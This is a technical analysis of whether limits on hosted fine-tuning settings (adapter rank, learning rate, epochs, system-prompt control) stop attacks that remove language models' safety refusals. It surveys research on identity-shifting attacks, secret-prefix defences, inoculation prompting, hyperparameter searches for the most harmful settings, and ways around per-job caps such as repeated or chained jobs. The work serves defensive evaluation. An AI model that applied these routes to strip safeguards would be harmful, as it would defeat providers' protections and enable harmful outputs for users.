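A fair test would keep the base model, training data, batch size, number of steps, trained layers, rule for α, test requests and judge the same at every rank. It would retune the learning rate for each rank, because customers can do that too. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) shows how much learning-rate tuning can change a comparison between LoRA and full fine-tuning, in this case for classifying prompts as safe or unsafe. Before the researchers tuned the learning rates, full fine-tuning scored about two points higher, and the equivalence test was inconclusive. Afterwards, LoRA scored 0.4 points higher, and the two methods were equivalent to within one point.

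How to choose the learning rate depends on whom the cap is meant to stop. For attackers, the provider should compare the worst result at each rank:

H(r) = the highest attack success rate (ASR) at rank r over all permitted learning rates

A cap at rank 8 protects against attackers only if H(8) is well below H at the higher ranks it excludes. The search should eventually include batch sizes and epochs, which an attacker can also change. To reduce the chance that luck makes a rank look safer or more harmful than it is, the provider should pick the most harmful learning rate using one set of requests, report its result on another, and repeat the jobs with different seeds.

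The Qwen2.5-1.5B grid described earlier is the closest thing to this test for refusals, but it has only two ranks and two learning rates. For the version with ordinary safety training, the worst result at rank 32 was only about six points below the worst at rank 128, so capping rank at 32 would have achieved little. For the Vaccine version, rank mattered much more at the lower learning rate than at the higher one, so a rank cap may help more if the provider has already capped the learning rate.

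To test whether a lower rank is safer for benign customers, the provider should tune at each rank with the learning rate that works best for the customer's task, then compare how safe the resulting models are. Otherwise a low rank can look safe only because the model has learned less of everything. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) argue for this approach in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*. They tuned four open models at ranks 16 and 64, with adapters on either some or all of the main matrices, but they averaged their main results over these settings, so the averages don't show whether the lower rank was safer.

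The provider would also need to check that the tuned models still give coherent answers. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that models tuned on multiple-choice questions often answered harmful requests with a single character, and that their automated judge, Llama Guard 3, labelled many of these answers unsafe. If one rank produces more broken models than another, such labels could suggest a difference in safety when the models differ only in competence.

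## Does control of the system prompt matter?

Control of the system prompt matters a great deal for benign customers and much less for attackers. Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, fine-tuned a model on mathematics problems and then served it with a system prompt telling it to avoid harm. The model answered 18% of harmful requests if the training examples had included the same safety prompt, but only 1% if they had not. Attackers don't need an unusual system prompt to remove refusals. Some customers also use unusual training prompts to keep their models from learning unwanted behavior, so banning such prompts could do harm.

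### Three kinds of control

A customer could control the prompt in three ways:

- **Training prompts:** the customer writes the system prompt in each training example.
- **Serving prompt:** the customer picks the system prompt that the finished model gets with each request.
- **Chat template:** the customer decides how software turns a conversation into the single string of text that the model reads, including the special markers around each speaker's turn.

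Hosted services usually let the customer choose the training and serving prompts but control the chat template themselves. The customer uploads messages labelled "system", "user" or "assistant", and the provider adds the template's markers. Anyone who runs an open model can also change the template, and TamperBench, a benchmark of tampering attacks, includes it among the settings it searches.

Keeping the chat markers in the template protects the model somewhat. When Lyu and colleagues tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat with a minimal template, the model answered 11.0% of harmful requests if the template included the markers and 40.1% if it left them out. But the rate rose to 46.4% when they kept the markers and put Alpaca's standard introductory wording inside them. A hosted customer controls that wording, because it is ordinary text.

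### How training ties behaviour to a prompt

The training objective in the first section has no term for what the model does under system prompts that are not in the training file. Suppose one step of plain gradient descent, with learning rate η, trains the model to give answer a to message u under system prompt s. The log-probability of a harmful answer h to a request q under another system prompt s′ then changes by about

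η × ∇log p(a | s, u) · ∇log p(h | s′, q)

The dot product is large if the same changes to the weights would make both answers more likely. Using the same system prompt for training and serving tends to increase it, because the model processes the same opening text both times. New behaviour can therefore be strong under the training prompt but weak under others.

The "obedience" examples from the section on training length relied on this link. Qi and colleagues call the method an identity-shifting attack. The system prompt gave the model a new, fully obedient identity, and in the ten training conversations the model acted out that identity on harmless requests. None of the moderation tools they tried flagged the examples.

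Before tuning, this system prompt often triggered refusals, and neither GPT-3.5 Turbo nor Llama-2-7b-Chat gave any fully harmful answers under it. After ten epochs, both models gave fully harmful answers to most of the harmful requests. A provider that had tested the prompt on the original model would have found no problem with it.

The researchers tested the tuned models under the same system prompt, so the experiment doesn't show how much harm would have remained under an ordinary one. Mixing ten refusals into the training data, without changing the prompt, cut GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 87.3% to 13.0%.

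### Serving with a safety prompt that training left out

Companies commonly train and serve a model with the same prompt, because a mismatch can make it worse at its task. Lyu and colleagues instead propose tuning without a safety prompt and then serving with one, a method they call "Pure Tuning, Safe Testing". Their main safety prompt was the one Meta recommended for Llama 2, which tells the model to be helpful while avoiding harmful content.

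The table shows their results after fine-tuning on school mathematics problems. The harm columns give the share of 400 harmful requests for which GPT-4 gave the model's answer the highest harmfulness score.

| Safety prompt in training | Safety prompt in serving | Llama-2-7b-Chat: harm | Llama-2-7b-Chat: maths | GPT-3.5 Turbo: harm | GPT-3.5 Turbo: maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not tuned | No | 2.8% | 20.3% | 27.3% | 71.1% |
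| Not tuned | Yes | under 1% | 6.5% | 0.8% | 69.5% |
| No | No | 11.0% | 33.4% | 22.8% | 72.7% |
| Yes | Yes | 18.1% | 33.5% | 27.0% | 73.1% |
| Yes | No | 6.8% | 31.6% | 36.3% | 71.0% |
| No | Yes | 1.1% | 30.0% | 4.5% | 72.4% |

Including the safety prompt in the training data made it far less effective. With the prompt in place, both models gave harmful answers less than 1% of the time before tuning, but 18.1% and 27.0% of the time after training on mathematics examples that included it. The examples may have taught the models to treat the prompt as a cue to answer whatever comes next. A company with a safety instruction in its prompt would use the same instruction in training and deployment if it followed OpenAI's advice to repeat its instructions in every training example.

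Using different prompts in training and serving does not by itself protect a model. The reliable benefit came from a safety prompt whose effect training had not weakened. GPT-3.5 Turbo did worst when the researchers trained it with the safety prompt and served it without that prompt. Replacing the safety prompt with a differently worded one after training also left noticeable harm.

Measured harm depends on the test. Lyu and colleagues built their 400 requests from categories in which tuned models often fail. The Llama model trained and served without a safety prompt had a harm rate of 11.0% on those requests, but 0.3% on an older set of 520.

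The loss of accuracy varied. Llama-2 kept about three-quarters of its improvement in mathematics when the safety prompt was added only at serving. But when the training examples used Alpaca's wording, accuracy fell from 33.1% with the same wording at serving to 21.8% with the safety prompt, barely above the untuned model's 20.6% with Alpaca's wording. A provider that imposed one serving prompt on everyone could therefore undo much of the improvement some customers had paid for. GPT-3.5 Turbo lost less than a point, but it had gained only a few points from tuning.

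Results on other data were mostly favourable. In a single run after tuning on OpenOrca, a general instruction dataset, adding the safety prompt at serving cut Llama-2's harm rate from 36.3% to 2.5% and left its accuracy on easy science questions at about 66%. On ChatDoctor, a set of medical conversations, the harm rate was already under 4% with matching prompts in tuning and serving, so there was little harm to reduce.

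For benign customers, adding a safety prompt only at serving may work better than stopping training early. Lyu and colleagues tracked Llama-2 over six epochs of fine-tuning on mathematics. When training and serving used the same prompt, accuracy and harm generally rose together, so a shorter job would have given up some accuracy for safety. When they added the safety prompt only at serving, harm stayed low throughout.

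Refusals in the training data help too, but mainly against requests that resemble them. Adding 2,483 harmful requests with safe answers cut harmful responses on the usual tests to close to zero. A further test used 100 requests that began like mathematics problems and ended with a harmful question. A model trained with the added refusals answered 12% of them when the safety prompt was used in both training and serving, compared with 4% when it was used only in serving. That gap comes from one run and 100 requests, so it is suggestive at best.

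### A secret prefix added by the provider

A provider can also use the link between prompt and behaviour to strengthen refusals. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Fine-tuning based Jailbreak Attack with Backdoor Enhanced Safety Alignment*, propose a method known as BackdoorAlign, which works like a backdoor with a safe purpose. The provider adds a few refusals to the customer's training file and puts a secret prefix z in front of the system prompt in each one. Training then minimizes

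−Σᵢ log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ) − Σⱼ log p(aⱼ | z + sⱼ, uⱼ; θ + Δθ)

The first sum covers the customer's examples and the second covers the provider's refusals. The plus sign in z + sⱼ means joining the two texts. Once the model is deployed, the provider puts z in front of every system prompt. Customers can still write whatever prompts they like, but never see the prefix.

The researchers tested the method against 100 harmful examples, using only 11 refusals and a prefix of 150 random tokens (words or parts of words). They counted any answer without a standard refusal phrase as a successful attack.

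| Training | Llama-2-7B-Chat | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.3% | 5.5% |
| Harmful examples | 94.9% | 75.6% |
| Harmful examples and 11 ordinary refusals | 34.9% | 60.0% |
| Harmful examples and BackdoorAlign | 3.6% | 14.9% |

Much of the protection depended on the prefix. When Wang and colleagues left it out at serving, the protected Llama model answered 26.2% of the requests. Adding the prefix to the model trained on ordinary refusals made almost no difference (33.1%), so the random text had little effect unless the model had been trained with it. Readable safety prompts also worked as prefixes, with 7.3% and 7.6% of requests answered, but a customer could guess them more easily.

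BackdoorAlign also reduced the attack success rate (ASR) for identity-shifting data, from 89.5% to 0.4% on Llama-2 and from 48.7% to 4.7% on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

The prefix also helped when the training data was benign. After training on 1,000 examples of translating questions into database code, Llama-2 answered 8.7% of harmful requests. When the provider added 55 prefixed refusals to the training data, it answered 0.7%, and its score on the database task fell only from 0.95 to 0.92. Since 0.7% is below the untuned model's rate, the prefix may have made the model more cautious in general. The usefulness tests covered reasoning, knowledge and conversation, so they might not reveal refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous.

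The method looked weaker when *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* retested it in January 2026. The paper compared five defences that act during training, with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct tuned for five epochs on a mixture of mathematics and harmful examples.

| Defence | Attack success rate (ASR) | Maths | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4% | 84.9% | 69.2% |
| SafeTune | 29.4% | 82.7% | 65.1% |
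| BackdoorAlign | 19.5% | 81.0% | 60.2% |
| Lisa | 12.6% | 83.2% | 66.3% |
| DeepAlign | 1.5% | 83.6% | 68.8% |
| The researchers' own method | 0.0% | 84.7% | 69.0% |

BackdoorAlign still prevented about four-fifths of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, but it had the lowest scores of the five on mathematics and MMLU, and its protection weakened as training continued. Wang and colleagues had found no loss of knowledge in Llama-2, which scored 44.3% on MMLU after the attack without a defence and 45.2% with BackdoorAlign.

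The retest used a newer model and 500 refusals instead of 11, and either change could explain the difference. The researchers also had an interest in their own method performing better. That method removes the part of each update that conflicts with safety, and it doesn't require control over prompts. If the result holds in other settings, a provider would have little reason to prefer a secret prefix.

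### Why customers may need unusual training prompts

Some customers can make their models safer by writing training prompts that ask for bad behaviour. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, add a system prompt to the training data that describes the trait they don't want the model to learn, then remove the prompt when they serve the model. In a simple demonstration, they used OpenAI's service to tune GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompt told the model to speak Spanish, the finished model answered new questions in English but still often used capitals.

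The same trick reduced the emergent misalignment described in the section on adapter size. Tan and colleagues tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code, on examples of cheating at a task, and on unpopular tastes in art and music. All three datasets made the model misaligned to some degree. One short training prompt that described the assistant as malicious greatly reduced the misalignment in every case, and the models still learned their narrow tasks. The data on tastes contained nothing harmful, so a benign customer might not expect it to cause misalignment.

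Their explanation is that the prompt makes the trait less surprising, so the model has less to learn. If the model gives the next correct token a probability p, the gradient of the loss with respect to that token's score is

−(1 − p)

If the model gives the correct next token probability p, the gradient of the loss with respect to that token's logit has size 1 − p, which is 0.9 at p = 0.1 and 0.2 at p = 0.8. A prompt that already makes the model speak Spanish therefore leaves only a small gradient towards Spanish. The Adam optimizer cancels much of any overall change in gradient size, but Spanish, the unwanted trait in this example, still makes up a smaller share of each update.

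Experiments with different prompts support this account. A prompt that closely resembled an effective one but didn't mention the flaw in the code did not protect the model. In another test, the researchers first taught a Qwen model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish. Telling the model that it was Bob then worked as an inoculation against Spanish. Inoculation worked less well in a similar test with a character called Alice, who wrote in capitals.

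In a separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) found that the method reduced unwanted behaviour in four settings without much loss of ability. In one setting, they changed the training prompts to request code that passes the supplied tests but fails on other inputs. Prompts that produced more of the unwanted behaviour before tuning were better at preventing it afterwards, so customers can compare candidate prompts on the original model before tuning it.

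If a provider fixed the training prompt, customers could not use it to inoculate a model. A filter on wording could also prevent this, because a prompt that inoculates a model may look much like one an attacker would write.

Inoculation can also hide a problem instead of removing it. Tan and colleagues found that a serving prompt about writing secure code could still bring out misalignment in a model they had inoculated against the effects of insecure code. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports misaligned answers from inoculated GPT-4.1 models under several system prompts, including a benign one. A customer could trigger this behaviour by accident with a routine prompt change. A test with only the default prompt could miss it, so providers should test tuned models under several system prompts, including the one from the training file.

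### What a fixed prompt would change

Requiring a fixed system prompt during training would hardly hinder an attacker who has harmful data. When Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 harmful examples, their system prompt only told the model to be helpful and follow instructions. A fixed prompt would interfere more with identity-shifting data, but an attacker could put instructions elsewhere in the training file.

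A fixed serving prompt is open to attack by the customer. The tests by Lyu and colleagues assume that a well-meaning company tunes the model and that the attacker is a member of the public who can only send it requests. On a hosted service, the attacker may be the customer who wrote the training data. A customer who knows the safety prompt can weaken its effect through training, as even harmless mathematics examples did. The provider would therefore have to keep the prompt secret, as in BackdoorAlign. With that defence, GPT-3.5 Turbo still answered about 41 of 275 harmful requests, even though the attack data was not designed to defeat it.

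How much a fixed system prompt hinders benign customers depends on the product. A customer whose tool does one unchanging job has little need to change the prompt. Wang and colleagues trained their dialogue summarizer and their database tool with a single short system prompt each, and a provider could lock such a prompt after training with little harm to the customer.

Other products rely on changing the prompt after training. A tutoring service might adjust it for each lesson, a shop's AI assistant might need it to include the current returns policy, and a software company might use it to give each client a different persona from one tuned model. Tuning a new model for every change would be slow and expensive.

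Those products could still work if the provider added its own text and left the customer's prompt in place. Lyu and colleagues did this with ChatDoctor by putting the safety prompt before ChatDoctor's own system prompt. The tuned model's usefulness score was 0.846 both with and without the addition. The main drawback is that the model has to process the extra text with every request, which is why Wang and colleagues stopped at 150 tokens.

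## Can an attacker still succeed within the permitted settings?

An attacker can very probably still succeed if the permitted settings leave room for ordinary customization. In 2023, when OpenAI let customers set only the number of epochs, researchers removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals. Researchers who searched for the most harmful settings on open models found effective ones for every model they tried. Limits seem more useful for supporting other defences, many of which withstand short or gentle training but fail against longer training.

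### The worst case over a permitted range

The worst-case measure from the section on adapter size extends to a whole permitted range P. Because an attacker also chooses the training file, it becomes

H(P) = the highest attack success rate (ASR) over all settings in P and all training files the provider accepts

Only tuned models that pass the provider's checks and can still do useful work count towards H. The ASR at the default settings is only one of the values compared, and it may be far below the highest.

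Shrinking P can't raise H, and it lowers H only if it removes every combination of settings that comes close to the maximum. The numbers in the following table are invented to compare H with the average for ordinary customers. The default is 3 epochs and a learning-rate multiplier of 1.

| Multiplier | Epochs | Share of ordinary customers | ASR, ordinary data | ASR, attacker's data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
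| 1 | 3 | 60% | 8% | 40% |
| 1 | 10 | 10% | 15% | 90% |
| 2 | 3 | 10% | 18% | 75% |
| 2 | 10 | 10% | 30% | 88% |
| 4 | 3 | 5% | 35% | 86% |
| 4 | 10 | 5% | 55% | 80% |

The average ASR for ordinary customers is 15.6%. If the provider caps the multiplier at 1 and the affected customers keep their number of epochs, the average falls to 9.8%, but H stays at 90% because the attacker can still choose 10 epochs. Testing the attack at the default settings would have given 40%, and the provider would have missed the problem. Also capping the epochs at 3 would lower H to 40%, but only for this training file.

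An attack's success can depend heavily on which training file the attacker uses. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* reports attacks that trained all the weights of Qwen2.5-1.5B on three different sets of harmful examples. Averaged over three sets of test requests, the version with ordinary safety training answered between 51% and 57%, whichever examples it was trained on. The version protected by the paper's method, Patcher, answered 21% after training on one set and 48% after training on another, so its advantage over ordinary safety training shrank from 30 points to 9. A provider that tests a limit on training settings with only one harmful file could likewise overestimate the protection it gives.

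### GPT-3.5 Turbo with one adjustable setting

OpenAI's 2023 service is the closest thing to a natural experiment on restricting settings. Qi and colleagues could set only the number of epochs. *Fine-tuning API hyperparameters*, an undated thread on OpenAI's developer forum, supports their account. In it, a customer complains that the service doesn't accept the learning-rate multiplier and batch size mentioned in the documentation, and an unidentified person replies that OpenAI now handles those settings internally.

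Ten harmful examples still raised the model's rate of fully harmful answers from 1.8% to 88.8%, and its average harmfulness score from 1.13 to 4.75. Fixing the number of epochs as well would probably not have prevented this kind of attack, since the number hardly affected the result with 100 examples. Qi and colleagues had assumed that the provider would control the training procedure and the attacker only the data.

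This case shows that taking settings away from customers is not enough by itself to stop an attack. It doesn't show that every fixed value would have failed. A much lower hidden learning rate might have weakened the attack, though perhaps it would also have worsened many customers' results. There was also no version of the service with fewer restrictions to compare it with.

Better screening would have stopped this attack without any limit on settings. OpenAI screened training files in 2023, but its system flagged none of the 100 harmful examples in the largest file. When Qi and colleagues had GPT-4 judge the same examples against a usage policy, it gave all 100 the highest harmfulness score.

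Qi and colleagues also proposed testing models after training. OpenAI and Microsoft now do this and block models that fail, so the 88.8% is not an estimate for today's services. These tests can still miss harmful behavior. One model that Qi and colleagues tuned gave fully harmful answers to 4.2% of ordinary test requests, but to 63.3% under conditions that an ordinary test wouldn't cover.

### Searching for the most harmful settings

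*TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) estimates something close to H for open models. The benchmark tests nine ways of undoing a model's safety training, including tuning on harmful data, tuning on harmless text and altering the model's internal activations. For each fine-tuning attack on each model, a search program runs 40 trials, using the results so far to choose the next settings.

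The search covers the learning rate and its schedule, the number of steps (from 16 to 1,024), the chat template and, for adapters, the rank. Harm is measured by a StrongREJECT score from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complies and how specific and convincing its answer is. This score isn't directly comparable with an attack success rate (ASR), which is a share of requests.

The researchers also test each tuned model on 560 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. They discard any trial in which the model loses more than 10% of its original score and report the most harmful model that remains. Without this rule, the search can select models that comply with every request but give mostly wrong answers. Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 59% to 18% when the researchers trained all its weights and selected for harmfulness alone.

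All 21 models reached a score above 0.74 under at least one attack while keeping most of their ability. The models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and no added defence reached between 0.86 and 0.90. Smaller searches on two models with 32 and 70 billion parameters gave similar results, so size alone doesn't seem to protect a model.

CRL, a defence in the benchmark that changes how a model represents harmful requests internally, shows the same pattern as the invented table. When Hossain and colleagues tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on harmless text, CRL lowered the average score from 0.35 to 0.26. Under deliberate attacks, the average was 0.85 with or without it. CRL isn't a limit on settings, but a provider that measured only accidental harm would also have overestimated its protection.

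The benchmark results are not enough to determine how much of the harm depends on good settings, because the researchers publish the best result of each search without a comparison against default settings or a list of the winning combinations. They report one comparison between a narrower and a wider range of settings. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they let the search choose among three optimizers instead of one, and the best attacks were no stronger, so a provider would have gained nothing by banning the two extra optimizers. Increasing the number of harmful examples from 64 to 3,000 raised the best scores from around 0.63 to around 0.7.

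The searched range is also wider than some hosted ranges. Its highest learning rate is 0.001, ten times Amazon's maximum for Nova. At the benchmark's fixed batch size of 16, a job of 1,024 steps makes about 12 passes over the 1,350-example file. That exceeds Nova's limit of 5 epochs but not OpenAI's limit of 50. Without the winning settings, we cannot tell how many of these attacks would fit within a range like Nova's.

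### What the theory of slow training implies

If a provider can't prevent harmful training altogether, it might make that training so slow that an attacker gives up. Rosati and colleagues worked out how far this can go for open models. They begin with a standard result for gradient descent, the simplest training method. Training is certain to settle if the number of steps k satisfies

k ≥ (L × ‖θ₀ − θ\*‖)² / ε²

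Here θ₀ is the starting weights, θ\* is a set of weights where training would settle, and ε is the gradient size below which training counts as settled. L measures the curvature of the training loss, or how quickly its slope can change. High curvature requires a low learning rate, about 1/L, because larger steps overshoot and make training diverge.

A defender can therefore slow training by increasing either the distance or the curvature. Increasing the distance has not worked well, since a pretrained model already starts close to good solutions for most tasks. Rosati and colleagues instead increase the curvature with a method called SpecDef. SpecDef enlarges the strongest effects of a few weight matrices and adds layers that cancel the change, so the model's answers stay almost the same. With a strong enough setting, attempts to tune Llama-3.1-8B on harmful data diverged at every learning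 rate the researchers tried.

They then prove that an attacker who holds the weights can undo the protection. If M is the largest singular value of any weight matrix (the most that the matrix can stretch an input), the attacker can choose a whole number k and reduce M to M^(1/k) by adding at most k − 1 layers for each original layer. The computation this takes grows only in proportion to the size of the model. They conclude that slowing training can prevent accidents and deter people with little computing power, but can't stop a capable attacker.

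Several of Rosati and colleagues' assumptions change when the provider runs the optimizer. A hosted customer can't add layers or edit the weights, so the proof of the attack doesn't apply. The customer also can't choose the optimizer, and can set the learning rate only within the permitted range. Rosati and colleagues consider defences that act once, before release, but a hosted provider can intervene at any step, so it can stop the job instead of making training difficult. SpecDef would also make little sense on a hosted service because it blocks training on all data, including the training that customers pay for.

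The attacker still chooses the data, though, and the data determine θ\* and how far away it is. In the 2023 experiments on Llama-2, ten examples changed the model's behaviour within a few steps. To set a safe limit, the provider needs a number of steps within which no attack can succeed, but the formula only gives a number that is always enough. Nobody has proved a safe limit for a real language model, and the Llama-2 results suggest that it would be too low for ordinary customers.

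### Limits as support for another defence

A hard limit on training could still make other defences more reliable. Many of them prepare a model for an attack of limited size. In the usual formulation, the defender looks for weights θ that solve

minimise over θ: the largest value of L(θ + δ) for any change δ in a set S

Here L is the model's loss on safe behaviour, δ is the total change an attacker makes to the weights, and S is the set of changes the defender prepares for. Once the weights are public, an attacker can make changes outside S. On a hosted service, the permitted range of settings limits the changes a customer can make, so the provider could try to choose a range that keeps those changes within S.

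In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) applied six defences to four open models, then, without such a limit, tuned each defended model on 9,000 harmful examples for three epochs at three learning rates. The model became more harmful in all 72 runs, by an average of 0.372 on the StrongREJECT scale. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at the highest learning rate, the defended models ended within 0.013 of the undefended one. However, one defence kept harm low on one model throughout. In some runs, the model also lost general ability.

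Zloczower and colleagues cite a rule from earlier security research that a defence should hold up when the attacker doubles the number of steps, because few attackers can run 100 steps but not 1,000. A hosted provider, however, can impose such a limit by refusing to run more than 100 steps.

A limit would also tell the defender how long an attack to prepare for. Patcher simulates an attack of a chosen length while it trains the model to stay safe. The theory behind it bounds the error in this training, and part of the bound grows with

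η × (T_test − T_train)

where T_train is the length of the simulated attack and T_test the length of the real one. With a maximum job length, the provider could set T_train to that maximum and remove this part. The derivation assumes that the simulated attack uses the same data as the real one, which a provider couldn't count on.

Some evidence suggests that limits and defences work well together. Rosati and colleagues tried to restore hazardous biology knowledge to models treated with nine earlier methods for removing or blocking it. At the lowest learning rate, seven of the nine models were still below the target accuracy when training stopped after 510 steps. At eight times that rate, all nine reached the target in 90 steps or fewer on average. A limit of 510 steps would have protected most of these models only if the provider had also kept the learning rate very low.

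Which limit helps depends on the defence. *Antibody* (2026) compares a defence of that name with Booster, one of the methods in the Qwen2.5-1.5B experiments. Under Booster, harm rose considerably when training went from 10 to 100 epochs, and it rose quickly with the learning rate. Under Antibody, the harm score stayed below 10% at every number of epochs tested, and it began to rise significantly only at a learning rate of 0.0001. A provider using Booster would therefore have reason to limit both settings, while one using Antibody might need to limit only the learning rate.

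Hossain and colleagues came closest to testing a capped range together with a defence. They weakened one of their attacks by allowing at most 64 steps and making only 2% of the data harmful. Against this attack, adjusting the Booster defence's own settings lowered Qwen3-8B's harm score from 0.56 to 0.07, but lowered the Llama-3-8B base model's score only from 0.56 to 0.41. Against the full attack, the score was at least 0.82 with every version of the two defences they adjusted.

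We can't attribute the better results to the shorter schedule alone, because the researchers changed the data at the same time. If the batch size stayed at 16, the weakened attack trained the model on only about 20 harmful examples in total, compared with 50, counting repeats, in the ten-example attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

### Making up for a low learning rate

A cap on one setting may only lead the attacker to change another. The Qwen2.5-1.5B experiments did not settle whether longer training can make up for a low learning rate, but results from Rosati and colleagues suggest that it can. The researchers tuned an undefended Llama-3.1-8B on harmful data and recorded the average number of steps it took to pass a harm score of 60%.

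| Learning rate | Steps needed | Rate × steps (relative) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 293 | 1 |
| 0.000005 | 96 | 1.6 |
| 0.000008 | 76 | 2.1 |
| 0.00001 | 63 | 2.2 |
| 0.00003 | 40 | 4.1 |

Lowering the learning rate to a thirtieth raised the number of steps needed only about sevenfold. If the same trend holds between these points, halving the rate requires about 1.5 times as many steps. Making up for a low rate therefore took fewer extra steps than the first section's reasoning suggests. This may be because harmful examples push the weights in a consistent direction, so small updates add up efficiently while large ones overshoot. The researchers also seem to have tested the model only every ten steps, which makes the fastest runs look slightly slower than they were, but this effect is too small to explain the difference.

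If a provider limited the product of the learning rate and the number of steps (last column), a limit just low enough to stop the run at 0.00003 would have allowed all the others. To stop every run in the table, the provider would have to base the limit on the slowest one. Customers who prefer a higher rate would then get less than a quarter of the training that this model could withstand at that rate. A separate maximum number of steps for each learning rate would fit these results better.

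The lowest learning rate in the table is also the lowest Amazon permits for Nova, and a few hundred steps is a normal length for a customer's job. However, Nova may respond quite differently.

The results with small adapters are more encouraging. In the Qwen2.5-1.5B experiments with a rank-32 adapter, the lower learning rate kept the ordinary version's harm rate at 1.3%, apparently through 2,000 steps. But that result is for one file, and one with a larger share of harmful examples might have worked faster, so H could be considerably higher.

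### Several jobs instead of one

A limit on each job doesn't necessarily limit what a customer can do in total. An attacker can run many jobs and keep the most harmful model. If a fraction p of the permitted combinations is harmful enough for the attacker's purpose, the chance of finding at least one in n random tries is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each try has a 5% chance of success, an attacker who makes 40 tries has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. If a new cap removes most of the harmful combinations of settings and cuts the chance per try to 1%, the attacker still has a 33% chance over 40 tries. Only a cap that cuts the chance per try to zero stops this kind of search completely. At the 2023 price of under $0.20 a job, 40 tries would cost less than $8. A search program that learns from earlier results, like the one Hossain and colleagues used, should need fewer tries.

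An attacker could also spread training over several jobs. If a service lets customers start a new job from a model they have already tuned, a per-job limit of C on the learning rate times the number of steps allows a total of J × C over J jobs. The provider could prevent this by counting the training already done on a model toward the limit for any model tuned from it. Because the provider keeps all the weights, it could also measure how far each new model has moved from the original and reject those that have moved too far. This would be more accurate than adding up limits, since the updates in separate jobs may partly cancel.

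Repeated jobs leave a record, which gives hosted providers an advantage over developers who release their weights. A customer who tunes the same small file dozens of times, or whose models keep failing the safety tests, looks unusual. The provider could limit the number of jobs, delay new ones after a failed test or have a person review the account. These measures depend on the provider recognizing when several accounts belong to the same customer.

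### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have measured the worst case for a real provider's permitted range with and without a cap. The provider would be in the best position to do this, and could run the same kind of search over both the current range and the capped one, with its file screening and safety tests active in each search.

The search would have to be thorough. With only 40 trials, a program covers a wide range more thinly than a narrow one, so it might miss the worst combination in the wide range, which could make the cap look useless or even harmful. Adding all the capped search's trials to the full-range results would prevent the cap from looking harmful, because every capped combination also belongs to the full range.

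Outside researchers could run a smaller version on a service that still accepts fine-tuning jobs, with the provider's permission. They would see only the combined effect of the cap and the provider's other safeguards. OpenAI's self-serve platform will soon close to new jobs.

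## How much customization value do limits cost?

A loose limit on training settings doesn't reduce the value of fine-tuning for most customers, because their best settings remain available. A limit tight enough to preserve the model's refusals can reduce that value a lot if the model has much to learn, but very little if it nearly knows the task already. Limits that have almost no effect on their own can also cause a large loss in combination. The best evidence comes from small open models, since no provider appears to have published a full comparison for its own service.

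### Defining the cost

Let A(s) be the score on a customer's task after tuning with settings s. If S is every combination the service could run and P is the permitted range, the limit costs this customer

C(P) = (highest A(s) for any s in S) − (highest A(s) for any s in P)

C(P), the customization value a customer loses because of the limits, is the counterpart to H(P), the attacker's best result. It is zero if the customer's best settings are still permitted. To get the loss for a whole service, the provider would average C(P) over its customers, perhaps weighting them by how much they use their models.

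The definition assumes that customers look for the best settings, and many probably don't. *Learning Rate Matters* (Lee, Ko and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 64 papers on improved versions of LoRA. Researchers used a single learning rate in 46 of those papers and tuned learning rate, batch size and rank together in only one, though they have more reason to search than most customers do. A customer who keeps the defaults loses nothing if the limits still permit them, so the average loss is probably well below the average C(P).

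### A cap on the learning rate and a minimum batch size

Lee and colleagues published enough results to calculate C(P) for several limits. They tuned Google's Gemma-3-1B with a rank-128 adapter for one epoch on 100,000 mathematics examples, using batch sizes of 16, 64 and 128 and twelve learning rates from 0.000011 to 0.0063. They ran each job three times. The best average accuracy on the test problems was 20.5%, at a learning rate of 0.00063 and a batch size of 64.

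The table gives the best accuracy that each limit would have allowed, with the cost in percentage points in brackets.

| Highest permitted learning rate | Any batch size | Batch size of 128 |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | 20.5% (0) | 20.3% (0.1) |
| 0.0002 | 20.0% (0.5) | 15.9% (4.5) |
| 0.00011 | 18.4% (2.0) | 13.7% (6.8) |
| 0.000063 | 15.5% (5.0) | 11.4% (9.0) |
| 0.00002 | 11.2% (9.3) | 7.0% (13.5) |

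Capping the learning rate at 0.0002 lowers the score by half a point if the customer can choose a batch size of 16. Requiring a batch size of at least 128 lowers it by 0.1 points if the customer can raise the learning rate. Together, the two limits lower it by 4.5 points, more than a fifth of the best score, so a provider that tested each limit separately would wrongly conclude that both were harmless. One epoch takes 6,250 steps at a batch size of 16 and only 782 at 128, so the larger batch needs a higher learning rate to make the same progress in one epoch.

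The half-point drop could be noise. The three runs at the best settings had a standard deviation of 0.79 points, which makes their average uncertain by about 0.5 points. C(P) also can't fall below zero, so random variation tends to make a harmless limit look slightly harmful. Noise can't explain the larger drops in the table. But every job lasted one epoch, and a customer who could train for longer would probably recover some of the lost points.

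### Adding a cap on rank

Lee and colleagues also tuned an even smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, on the same kind of data at ranks 8 and 128. The next table uses their results at a batch size of 64.

| Highest permitted learning rate | Rank 8 or 128 | Rank 8 only |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | 49.6% (0) | 49.0% (0.6) |
| 0.00002 | 48.4% (1.2) | 33.0% (16.6) |
| 0.000011 | 43.1% (6.5) | 29.5% (20.1) |

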